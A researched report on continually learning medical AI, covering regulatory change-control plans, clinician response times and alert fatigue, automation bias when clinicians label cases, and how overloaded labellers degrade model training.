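If a system is a medical device, its maker has to show that a version retrained on new labels is still safe before releasing it, and a regulator may have to agree. Requiring a full application for every update would make frequent updates impractical for a system that learns continually.

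The FDA lets makers describe future updates in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without a new application for each. According to Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, the plan has to set limits on what may change, specify the tests for each kind of change, and connect updates to monitoring, so that a fall in performance prompts action. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for an assessment of the benefits and risks of the planned changes.

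VIOLA-AI was a research system and had no such plan, but its results show how one could work. Suppose a plan allowed retraining on new head CTs as long as neither the share of bleeds found nor the share of bleed-free scans cleared fell by more than two percentage points on the held-out cases. Version 3 found every bleed but would have failed, because the share of bleed-free scans cleared fell from 94% to 90%. The maker would have had to adjust the cutoff or collect more labels. White and colleagues' update added three devices to the nine already known, which a plan that covered only better recognition of those nine would not have allowed.

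The Oslo team used its held-out cases to choose which version to deploy. Each time a team reuses the same cases this way, it becomes more likely to pick a version that happens to suit those scans. A system updated monthly would need to refresh its test set, which also takes expert labels. Random audits could supply them if the system kept the audited cases out of training.

A plan also constrains the request policy. If it specifies that two radiologists label each training case, a busy department can't switch to one without checking whether the plan allows it. The department must also check before changing what triggers a request, because that alters the mix of cases in the training data.

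In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is revising its approach through a programme for software and AI. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be limited in scope, proportionate to risk, supported by evidence and transparent to users, and should cover the device's whole life.

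Ardic and Dinc explain that two sets of rules overlap in the European Union. The Medical Devices Regulation requires makers to keep collecting evidence on safety and performance after a device goes on sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Article 43 of the Act contains an equivalent of the American plan. If the maker specified a change to a continually learning system at the first assessment, that change does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment under the Act.

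Article 15 requires makers of systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A radiologist who sees the model's answer before giving a label could create such a loop. CHILD, the skin-lesion detector described earlier, never changes its weights, but its stored answers change later decisions, so a cautious maker would treat it as a system that keeps learning.

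Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A "confirm" button beside the model's answer would be a poor way to collect labels under this article, because it could encourage that tendency.

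Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest, so makers and hospitals should check the Act's current text before planning around either date.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, hospitals that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't set a limit on how many cases one person can oversee in an hour, so each hospital has to work out how many one person can oversee properly from its own staffing and response times.

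## Hospital records of response times and alert load

Few hospitals have logs of label requests, because few systems send any. But hospital logs of alarms, messages, sepsis alerts and drug warnings show how fast clinicians respond and how many prompts they already receive. A department can use these figures to set deadlines that clinicians can meet, and to decide which requests may interrupt someone and which should be held and sent in a batch.

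### Response times in four settings

How soon an answer must arrive to affect care varies widely across a hospital. In the operating theatre, it may have to arrive before the surgeon's next step. In intensive care, staff have seconds to react if a heart stops, but perhaps an hour or more to decide whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A scan from the emergency department usually needs an answer within an hour, while a routine outpatient scan or biopsy can often wait a day or more.

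The most useful figures come from emergency imaging. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) tested a model that drafts reports on plain X-rays and flags unexpected collapsed lungs that need urgent attention. The flags ran in the background, hidden from radiologists. Across 97,651 images, a flag was ready a median of 24 seconds after imaging ended. Radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes, and a quarter of the notifications took 56 minutes or more.

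If radiologists answered label requests at that pace, between a quarter and a half of the requests would miss a 30-minute deadline. Escalating at 15 minutes would send about three-quarters of requests to another radiologist. Radiologists might answer a visible request faster, because they could open that scan first.

The model raised 78 flags in 80 days, about one a day for a group of 12 hospitals, and 56 of them were correct. Prompts this rare can interrupt people without adding much to their work. With so few flags, however, the model missed nine of the 33 cases it was meant to catch.

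Intensive care is at the other extreme. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about 40 an hour. A nurse with two patients would hear about 80 an hour. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action.

The best recent figures on how quickly staff respond to bedside monitors come from three Swedish emergency departments. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms after 132 seconds. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was high-severity, and for every 4.8 when it was low-severity. At those rates, a rise from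 120 to 240 alarms an hour would add about one second to the response to high-severity alarms and 25 seconds to the response to low-severity ones. A request for a training label would be low-severity. Staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button, so the 11-second median measures how long they take to reach the monitor and doesn't include the time to make a diagnosis.

The data are weakest for the operating theatre. *Secure Messaging and Telephone Use for Clinician-to-Clinician Communication* counted messages and calls for 1,057 resident doctors but did not measure how quickly they responded. In a month, the median anaesthetics resident handled 19 secure messages and spent 211 minutes on the phone. The median emergency medicine resident handled 590 messages. A label request sent as a message would therefore reach an anaesthetist through a channel they seldom use, and a phone call would interrupt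 the operation. Until a hospital has measured response times in its own theatres, it should assume that nobody will answer a training request before the operation ends.

Huang and colleagues found that radiologists doing routine reporting took an average of 189 seconds to document an X-ray study, or 160 seconds when they started from the model's draft. Three minutes per label is therefore realistic for a simple image. The wait before a radiologist opens a routine scan can be far longer, but this delay matters little for training labels. Pathology is similar, and its residents have few interruptions, with a median of no messages and 18 phone minutes a month.

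Most doctors already switch tasks often. In *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* (2025), senior physicians each day handled a median of 30 secure messages and switched between patients' records 107 times. Sending one of these physicians 20 label requests a day as messages would increase their typical message load by two-thirds. Doctors might open the requests quickly, since interns in *Effect of Smartphone-Based Messaging on Interns and Nurses* opened nurses' messages after a median of 35 seconds, but answering would take longer.

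### Sepsis alerts that ask for a judgement

The sepsis alerts at five Johns Hopkins hospitals most resemble label requests. The hospitals' Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) puts an icon in a patient's record when it estimates a high risk of sepsis. A doctor or other prescriber can open the alert and enter whether the patient has sepsis now. No pop-up blocks their work, and they do not have to reply.

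*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports how clinicians responded to 31,591 alerts. They evaluated 53% within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. If clinicians responded to label requests at the same rates, a policy that needed a label within an hour for the patient's care would use its fallback in 47% of cases, and one that could wait three hours would use it in 27%. A policy that needed labels only for weekly training might lose little more than the 11% that clinicians never evaluated.

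Clinicians achieved this under a very light load. Alerts averaged about 13 per hospital per day, and the 1,965 clinicians who answered at least one entered an average of 14 evaluations each over a study that lasted up to two years. A radiologist who labels 20 scans a day would exceed that average on the first day. Even at this load, clinicians were 6% less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received more alerts than usual in the previous day.

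Prompt responses to sepsis alerts were associated with earlier antibiotic orders. Among 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared, the median time from alert to order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed sepsis within three hours than when nobody did. It was 1.12 hours shorter when a clinician entered any evaluation within three hours, whether or not it confirmed sepsis, than when nobody did. Both figures are adjusted for age, severity, symptoms, shift and unit workload.

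Faster answers may not have caused the faster treatment. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may confirm the alert and order antibiotics in the same few minutes, and would have ordered them without the alert. A patient with vague symptoms is likely to get both a slower answer and slower treatment. The comparison group for the 1.85-hour figure also includes patients whose alerts were dismissed, and doctors have no reason to treat sepsis they have just decided a patient doesn't have. Statistical adjustment can't remove these effects entirely, because the records don't show how strongly the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert.

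Trials of alerts don't show whether responding faster helps either, because they compare having alerts with not having them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% with usual care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems. To measure the effect of faster responses, a hospital would have to vary response times deliberately, for example by assigning some shifts a clinician whose only task was to answer alerts.

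### Overridden alerts

Clinicians override most drug alerts, closing the alert and continuing with the order. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites rates above 90% for medication alerts.

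Overriding an alert is often the right decision, such as when it warns about a drug the patient has taken safely for years. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. But physicians who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss the ones that matter. In a survey in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. When their hospital removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly, so those alerts probably had very little effect.

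The response also depends on how hard an alert is to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they applied to, compared with 54.2% for warnings and 1.0% for reminders. Part of that difference arises because hospitals tend to reserve mandatory alerts for the clearest dangers. A developer who wants more labels might be tempted to block the screen until someone answers, but the system would then train on clicks that clinicians may have made only to clear the screen.

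### Overload and repetition

A request policy can cause two different problems, too many prompts and too many pointless ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate them using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records included 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of their reminders.

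Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient in the same year. Both associations held in the same statistical model, so neither was just a proxy for the other. Acceptance did not vary with the number of visits a clinician handled in a year.

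If the first association is causal, adding reminders can eventually reduce the total number accepted. This table starts from 20% acceptance at three reminders per visit, close to the study's medians, and applies the 30% reduction.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.6% | 57 |
| 3 | 20.0% | 60 |
| 4 | 14.0% | 56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49 |
| 6 | 6.9% | 41 |

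The number three would not apply to label requests, but a similar peak might exist, and a department could look for it by raising the query rate in steps and counting answers. The association may not be causal, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those with more reminders per visit may have had more complicated patients. They also found an association in the opposite direction, with clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepting more reminders.

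One study found no sign that clinicians tired of a reminder simply because it was old, since acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Six is a small sample, however, and in an earlier study it cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Later records suggest that clinicians are much more likely to accept an alert that tells them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of these warnings overall, with no downward trend from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had used such a painkiller before. The paper's counts imply that they accepted 96% of the rest, which were more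 likely to tell them something new.

Evidence on backlog is weaker. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* examined alerts that arrived silently in physicians' inboxes. The odds of one kind of follow-up action were about half as high when more than 157 notifications were waiting as when 42 or fewer were. The interval for that ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0, so the result is borderline.

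A limit on requests per clinician addresses overload but not repetition. An uncertainty trigger can stay within that limit and still send ten nearly identical scans from the same faulty scanner. The system should group similar cases, request a label for one or two of them, and avoid re-sending unanswered requests. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that postponing an alert saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert came back.

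### Immediate questions and batches

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people study many outputs over days or weeks and may retrain the model. Immediate label requests suit real-time oversight, and batched requests suit systemic oversight. If an expert doesn't answer in time to help the patient, the request can move to the next batch.

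| Setting | An answer can change care for | Closest recorded figure | Suitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating theatre | Seconds to minutes | Phone use: 211 minutes a month | Immediate only if the answer could change the operation; training labels afterwards, from the recording |
| Intensive care | Seconds for alarms, hours for sepsis | Alarms confirmed in 11 seconds (emergency departments); 53% of sepsis alerts evaluated in an hour (several types of ward) | No new sounds; a silent flag with a deadline of one to three hours, and a batch for training |
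| Emergency imaging | Minutes to an hour | Urgent finding passed on in 24.5 minutes | Immediate for doubtful urgent scans, with early escalation; a batch for the rest |
| Routine reporting and pathology | A day or more | 160 to 189 seconds of work per X-ray study | Batch |

The time radiologists have for labeling limits the query rate for the batch. In fifteen minutes at the end of a shift, a radiologist can provide four labels at 189 seconds each. Five radiologists can therefore provide 20 labels a day, which is the 5% query rate for a department with 400 daily scans. If four of those labels are for patients who need an immediate answer, each radiologist will be interrupted less than once a day on average, and the other 16 labels can wait for the batch. A 20% rate would take each radiologist about 50 minutes a day, and changing when the requests arrive would not reduce that time.

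AI could free some of this time. The drafts in Huang and colleagues' study saved 29 seconds per X-ray exam, so a radiologist who reported 60 exams in a shift would save about half an hour, enough for nine labels. The true saving could be anywhere from eight to 51 minutes. A department would also have to reserve that time for labelling, or it could be filled with more scans.

The end of a shift is convenient but may not be the best time for label requests, because clinicians are tired and want to go home. If the department has a quiet period earlier in the day, that could work better. For the interns, message volume peaked in mid-morning and reading delays were longest at 8 a.m., so a batch at either time would compete with ward rounds. Opening a patient's record is also a poor trigger for requests. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*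 (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared then, because they had opened the record for another reason.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found through interviews that leaders responsible for quality and safety feared a missing alert more than too many alerts. A committee with that outlook would tend to lower the threshold for requesting a label after every missed case. The clinicians who answer the requests should therefore have a say in the query rate, so that someone defends the limit once it is set.

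### Why a dismissal is not a label

Response times in alert logs are likely to be shorter than response times for label requests. The logs record clicks, and a doctor who has already chosen a drug can close a warning about it without reconsidering. A label request requires someone to look at a case and decide, and they may never have met the patient. Response rates for alerts could be higher or lower than those for label requests. Doctors may welcome a request for their opinion more than a warning that their choice may be wrong, but the request is also more work.

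Closing a drug warning unread leaves the doctor's plan in place, but if closing a label request counted as "no bleed", the system would store a false label whenever a busy radiologist closed a request unread and the scan showed a bleed. The form needs a separate way to decline, which stores nothing. Clinicians will use such an option if they have it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, they chose "remind me next visit" for 14.6% of alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease.

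TREWS recorded clinicians' real judgements of its alerts. Among patients who met the criteria for sepsis when their records were later reviewed, clinicians had confirmed only 71% of the alerts they evaluated. A system that stored those answers would have labelled the other 29% as free of sepsis. Some of those answers were probably right at the time, because a patient can develop sepsis after the alert. But for sepsis patients who later had a full course of antibiotics, clinicians were 15% more likely to dismiss overnight alerts than those at other times, and 13% less likely to dismiss those from the day shift. The adjusted figures are higher than average for all three shifts, which is impossible, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the hour does influence the answer, the labels used to train a model would miss more sepsis cases at night, even if clinicians answered every request before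 its deadline.

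## Experiments on clinicians who label and review

A label that arrives on time can still be wrong, and two clinicians may label the same case differently. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often clinicians agree as part of a study of correcting clinical AI systems. The systems made decisions step by step through recorded hospital stays, and an AI judge flagged the first decision in each stay that looked like an error. Ten annotators with clinical backgrounds then rated the same 50 decisions.

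The annotators' agreement was poor. Chen and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which works like the kappa in the sleep study but allows more than two raters. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. If annotators answer yes half the time, two of them would agree on 50% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.16 means they agree on 58%.

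Most label requests call for a simpler judgment. In the main part of the study, three annotators rated each decision. They agreed much more on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (0.63 on a similar scale) than on the level of harm (0.23). The annotators could compare the final diagnosis with the hospital's recorded one, which a radiologist answering a label request would not have. Even so, a system will probably get more consistent labels by asking what a scan shows than how dangerous a mistake would be.

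Senior physicians settled the widest disagreements among the three annotators, which affected 23% of decisions. They also checked a random tenth of the remaining decisions and changed only 2% of those from acceptable to unacceptable, from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to which labels needed a senior opinion, but measuring it required all three annotators to read every case.

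### What a correction repairs and what it breaks

Chen and colleagues then tested how a system responds to feedback. They took 150 apparent errors from a Chinese cardiology ward, an American hospital database and a set of teaching cases. They restarted each case four times from the point of the error, under a different condition each time: no feedback, a message that the system's decision had not been accepted, a structured correction, and the same correction in ordinary prose. The correction gave the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Annotators rated what the system did next without knowing which feedback it had received.

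| Feedback | Error gone at the next decision | New potential harm within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejection alone did almost nothing to repair errors. The prose correction repaired 72.6% of them, so repair depended on the correction's content rather than its format. But new problems unrelated to the original error were 10.5 percentage points more common after a structured correction than after a rejection (95% interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of cases ended with the error repaired, a defensible next decision and no new danger.

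A language model had drafted the corrections. Annotators considered 72% of them clinically valid and found that 9% introduced a new risk, which is too few to account for all the new harm. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following corrections after new test results had made them out of date.

The corrections went into the system's input and did not change its weights, so the study can't show how a stored label affects later patients. It does suggest that the correction form needs space for the right action when the model proposes a treatment plan, because marking the plan "wrong" doesn't identify a better one. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows bleeding, doesn't need that space because "wrong" also gives the right answer. The system should also record which test results the clinician had seen, because the correct answer can change within days as new results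 arrive.

### Readers who see a wrong suggestion

Automation bias can lead clinicians to repeat a model's errors in their labels. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting suspected breast cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI product. As *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

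| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may simply have been hard to read. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far too high for a tool in general use, but it is more realistic for label requests. In the earlier audit example, the model was wrong on 30 of 100 uncertain scans. If the radiologists saw the model's answers and performed as they did in this experiment, very experienced ones would get about 14 of those 30 right and inexperienced ones about six.

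A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include unaided reading. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Median sensitivity on these fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that the readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these mammograms when they had the tool.

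The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the tool had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example in which the tool marked three areas but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this mammogram when reading alone, and two did so with the tool. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

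In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms did mislead some readers. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. Only nine readers took part, and each percentage comes from 30 ratings. The British readers were experienced too, so experience seems to protect better against false alarms than against missed disease.

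AI suggestions can still help on average. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. Label requests tend to concern hard cases, so average results for AI assistance probably overstate the quality of labels that clinicians give while seeing the model's answer.

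### Showing or hiding the draft

A request can include the model's draft answer, which saves time. In the X-ray study described earlier, a draft report saved 29 seconds per exam. At that rate, hiding the draft on 20 requests a day would take a department about ten extra minutes, which is worthwhile to get labels that don't repeat the model's mistakes.

Another design reveals the draft only after the clinician has submitted an answer. None of these experiments compared that design with one that shows the draft from the start, but some used part of it. Chen and colleagues locked annotators' ratings before the annotators could see the drafted correction. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms alone, then reconsidered them with the AI's output. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents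 now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends the same order for everyday reading, but this is a breast radiologist's opinion, not a trial result.

A revised answer is hard to interpret because the residents changed theirs for different reasons. When they changed a mammogram's category, it was about equally often because the AI had pointed out something they had missed or because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A system should therefore store both the original and the revised answer. If they differ, it could ask a second reader who has seen neither the draft nor the first reader's answers. Counting how often clinicians switch to the model's answer would also show how strongly the draft influences them.

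Hiding the model's draft creates more work when the label is an outline. A reasonable compromise is to ask the clinician first whether there is a bleed and where, save that answer, and then show the model's outline for correction. The clinician might still accept a poor edge, but the draft could not have influenced their decision about whether blood was present.

A radiologist who knows that requests come only when the model is uncertain can guess the model's output from the request alone. Mixing random audit cases into the same queue would make that guess less reliable.

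### Rare findings, long sessions and interruptions

The mix of cases also changes how people read them. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave breast radiologists a set of old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had found 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The radiologists in the study found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

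Some of that change may have occurred because the study's answers had no consequences for a patient. But it also fits a wider pattern. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School as warning that missed findings become more common as disease becomes rarer. A batch of uncertain scans may contain many bleeds, while a batch of random audits contains few. The same radiologist could then raise too many alarms in the first and miss bleeds in the second. Mixing the two in one queue would at least make radiologists apply the same standard to both.

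Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had the radiologists repeat the reading six weeks later with AI output. The radiologists then found 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. Per 100 mammograms, wrong answers fell from about 26 to about 20, but missed cancers rose from nine or ten to 12 or 13. A hospital that counted only wrong labels would prefer the AI output, even though it led radiologists to miss more cancers.

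None of these experiments tested the effect of long sessions or deliberate interruptions, so the evidence on fatigue still comes mainly from hospital records, such as those of sepsis alerts that clinicians dismissed overnight. Taib's group recorded reading time, and AuntMinnie reports a median of 25 seconds for mammograms with no AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The heavily marked mammograms may also have been harder to read.

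Existing data from the Chen study could help. Each annotator rated about 410 decisions in the main part alone, split into six blocks. Because the researchers randomized the order of the cases, comparing the first block with the last would show whether agreement changed as the work went on. But these annotators could choose when to stop, so their results would be a poor guide to how a radiologist performs at the end of a night shift.

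### Physicians who approve an AI's consultations

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a more demanding kind of review, in which a physician checks a whole consultation. The system, g-AMIE, questions a patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or advice. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reviews and edits both, then decides whether to send the message or follow up with the patient. Google Research describes a separate study of the related AMIE system in which a physician had to watch every conversation live.

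Twenty physicians with a median of 12 years' experience reviewed consultations in which actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Some consultations were by g-AMIE, and others were by early-career doctors or by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who followed the same rules as g-AMIE. The reviewers did not know which consultations came from the AI.

Reviewing g-AMIE took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician who can do three consultations an hour would be able to do five reviews. Reviews of g-AMIE took slightly longer than reviews of the human clinicians, probably because its notes were longer. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewing and editing took considerable effort.

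Independent physicians rated the overall quality of the reviewed consultations favourably in 68% of scenarios when g-AMIE had done the questioning, compared with 35% when early-career doctors had done it and 43% when nurse practitioners and physician assistants had. The reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The independent physicians also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 26 scenarios.

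The reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, but these problems are not visible in that figure. If g-AMIE had trained on the edited diagnoses as correct labels, it would have learned from more harmful changes than helpful ones. The independent physicians' ratings are also opinions, and the reviewers had no special training for the task. Clinicians can disagree even about what a text contains. When medical students checked 1,309 turns of earlier AI dialogues for medical advice, agreement among three raters was 80%.

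Edits generally improved the human clinicians' diagnoses, which were less accurate to begin with. When most drafts are right, a reviewer has few errors to fix and many chances to introduce one. This is a reason to spend clinicians' time on cases where the model is likely to be wrong, as an uncertainty trigger does, provided the draft doesn't mislead them.

### Second opinions only where they are needed

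Asking several experts about every case would reduce the effect of one person's mistake, but it would multiply the work. Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, propose a method that asks two experts first and consults more only if their answers leave too much doubt. It gives each expert a trust score,

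trust = (answers estimated correct + 1) / (answers given + 2).

If the method estimates that 17 of an expert's 18 answers are correct, the expert's trust score is 0.9. The method has no known right answers to check against, so it estimates correctness by comparing the experts' answers with one another.

Suppose every radiologist has a trust score of 0.9, and the system stops asking for opinions once it is 95% confident about whether a scan shows bleeding. If the first two radiologists answer yes, the weight for bleeding is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the weight against is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Confidence is 0.81 / 0.82, or 98.8%, so the system stops. If they disagree, confidence is 50%. A third opinion raises it to 90%, and a fourth that agrees with the third raises it to 98.8%.

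In one test, online crowd workers sorted tweets about the weather. The method reached 88% accuracy with an average of six answers per tweet, while asking a fixed number of workers took 12. In the medical test, on images of brain tumours, six neural networks stood in for the experts. No clinicians took part in either test, so the method may not halve the number of answers needed in a radiology department.

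The method also saves work only in comparison with a large panel. A department that now gets one label per case would do at least twice the work, because every request goes to at least two people. Twenty requests a day would need 40 readings, or two hours at three minutes each. A variant with fewer readings could add a second expert only when the first disagrees with the model's hidden draft, though it would miss errors that the first expert and the model share.

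The confidence calculation assumes that experts make their mistakes independently. Two radiologists who have seen the same wrong draft may both repeat it, and the system would then stop requesting labels at 98.8% confidence in a wrong label. Both readers therefore need to label without seeing the draft.

The method can also overload its best experts. Bary and colleagues measured how unevenly the work was shared, on a scale where 0 means equally and values near 1 mean that a few experts do nearly all of it. On the tumour images, with the confidence threshold at 80%, always asking the most trusted experts first gave 0.61. A rule that also favours experts with little track record gave 0.13. In a hospital, the first rule would send the most requests to the most reliable radiologist, whose answers would slow down and might get worse. The method would be slow to detect a decline in quality because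 it treats each expert's reliability as fixed.

### Changing the number of requests

None of these experiments varied how often a learning system queried clinicians during their normal work. Researchers chose the number of cases in advance, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI are not yet understood. One of the unknowns is how many requests per shift are safe.

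A hospital could measure how the number of label requests affects errors by randomly assigning days to 20 or 40 requests and including old scans whose correct answers are known from surgery or follow-up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in label errors from 5% to 10%, it would need about 435 of these scans at each request level. At five a day, that would take 87 days per level, or longer if some radiologists make many more errors than others. In the same trial, the hospital could show radiologists the model's draft on a random half of the requests. It could include some wrong drafts among the old scans, because errors there could not harm patients.

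## Simulations of what overload does to the model

Until a hospital runs such a trial, only arithmetic and simulations can show how overload would affect the model. Overloaded clinicians may answer less accurately, leave certain kinds of request unanswered, or accept the model's own output as the label, each of which harms the model in a different way.

### When extra labels teach less

Suppose radiologists answer yes-or-no questions, and every label has the same chance e of being wrong. Then n labels carry about as much information as

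n × (1 − 2e)²

correct ones. With a 5% error rate, 100 labels include 95 right answers and five wrong ones. Each wrong answer cancels a right one, which leaves a net 90, so any pattern in the labels looks 90% as strong as it really is. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) derives this factor of 1 − 2e. The number of cases it takes to detect a pattern grows with the inverse square of the pattern's strength, so the 100 labels are worth 0.9² × 100, or 81. The same squared term appears in the sample sizes that *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) derives, although those bounds are loose.

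In this table, the error rate rises by one percentage point for every ten labels above 100. These error rates are invented.

| Labels from one radiologist | Error rate | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 81 |
| 150 | 10% | 96 |
| 200 | 15% | 98 |
| 300 | 25% | 75 |

The labels' total value to the model peaks at about 183 labels, and the model learns less from 300 labels than from 100. Extra labels become a poor use of time well before the peak. Going from 150 to 200 takes another two and a half hours and adds the equivalent of two correct labels. If three radiologists shared the 300 labels and each kept to a 5% error rate, the labels would be equivalent to 243 correct ones.

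To replace the invented figures, a hospital would have to measure each radiologist's error rate at several workloads. The trial of 20 against 40 requests a day would measure it at two. If the error rate is 5% at 20 requests, the model learns more from 40 requests as long as the rate there stays below 18%. If the rate rose to 10%, 40 requests would therefore still be better for training, but the error rate would double for patients whose care depended on the answers.

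The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every case. Angluin and Laird proved in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) that a system can learn under those conditions if fewer than half the labels are wrong. Even the right rule will disagree with some labels, so the system should choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest. But tired clinicians probably make most of their errors on hard cases, which an uncertainty trigger selects. The hospital would therefore also need to measure error rates separately for easy and hard scans.

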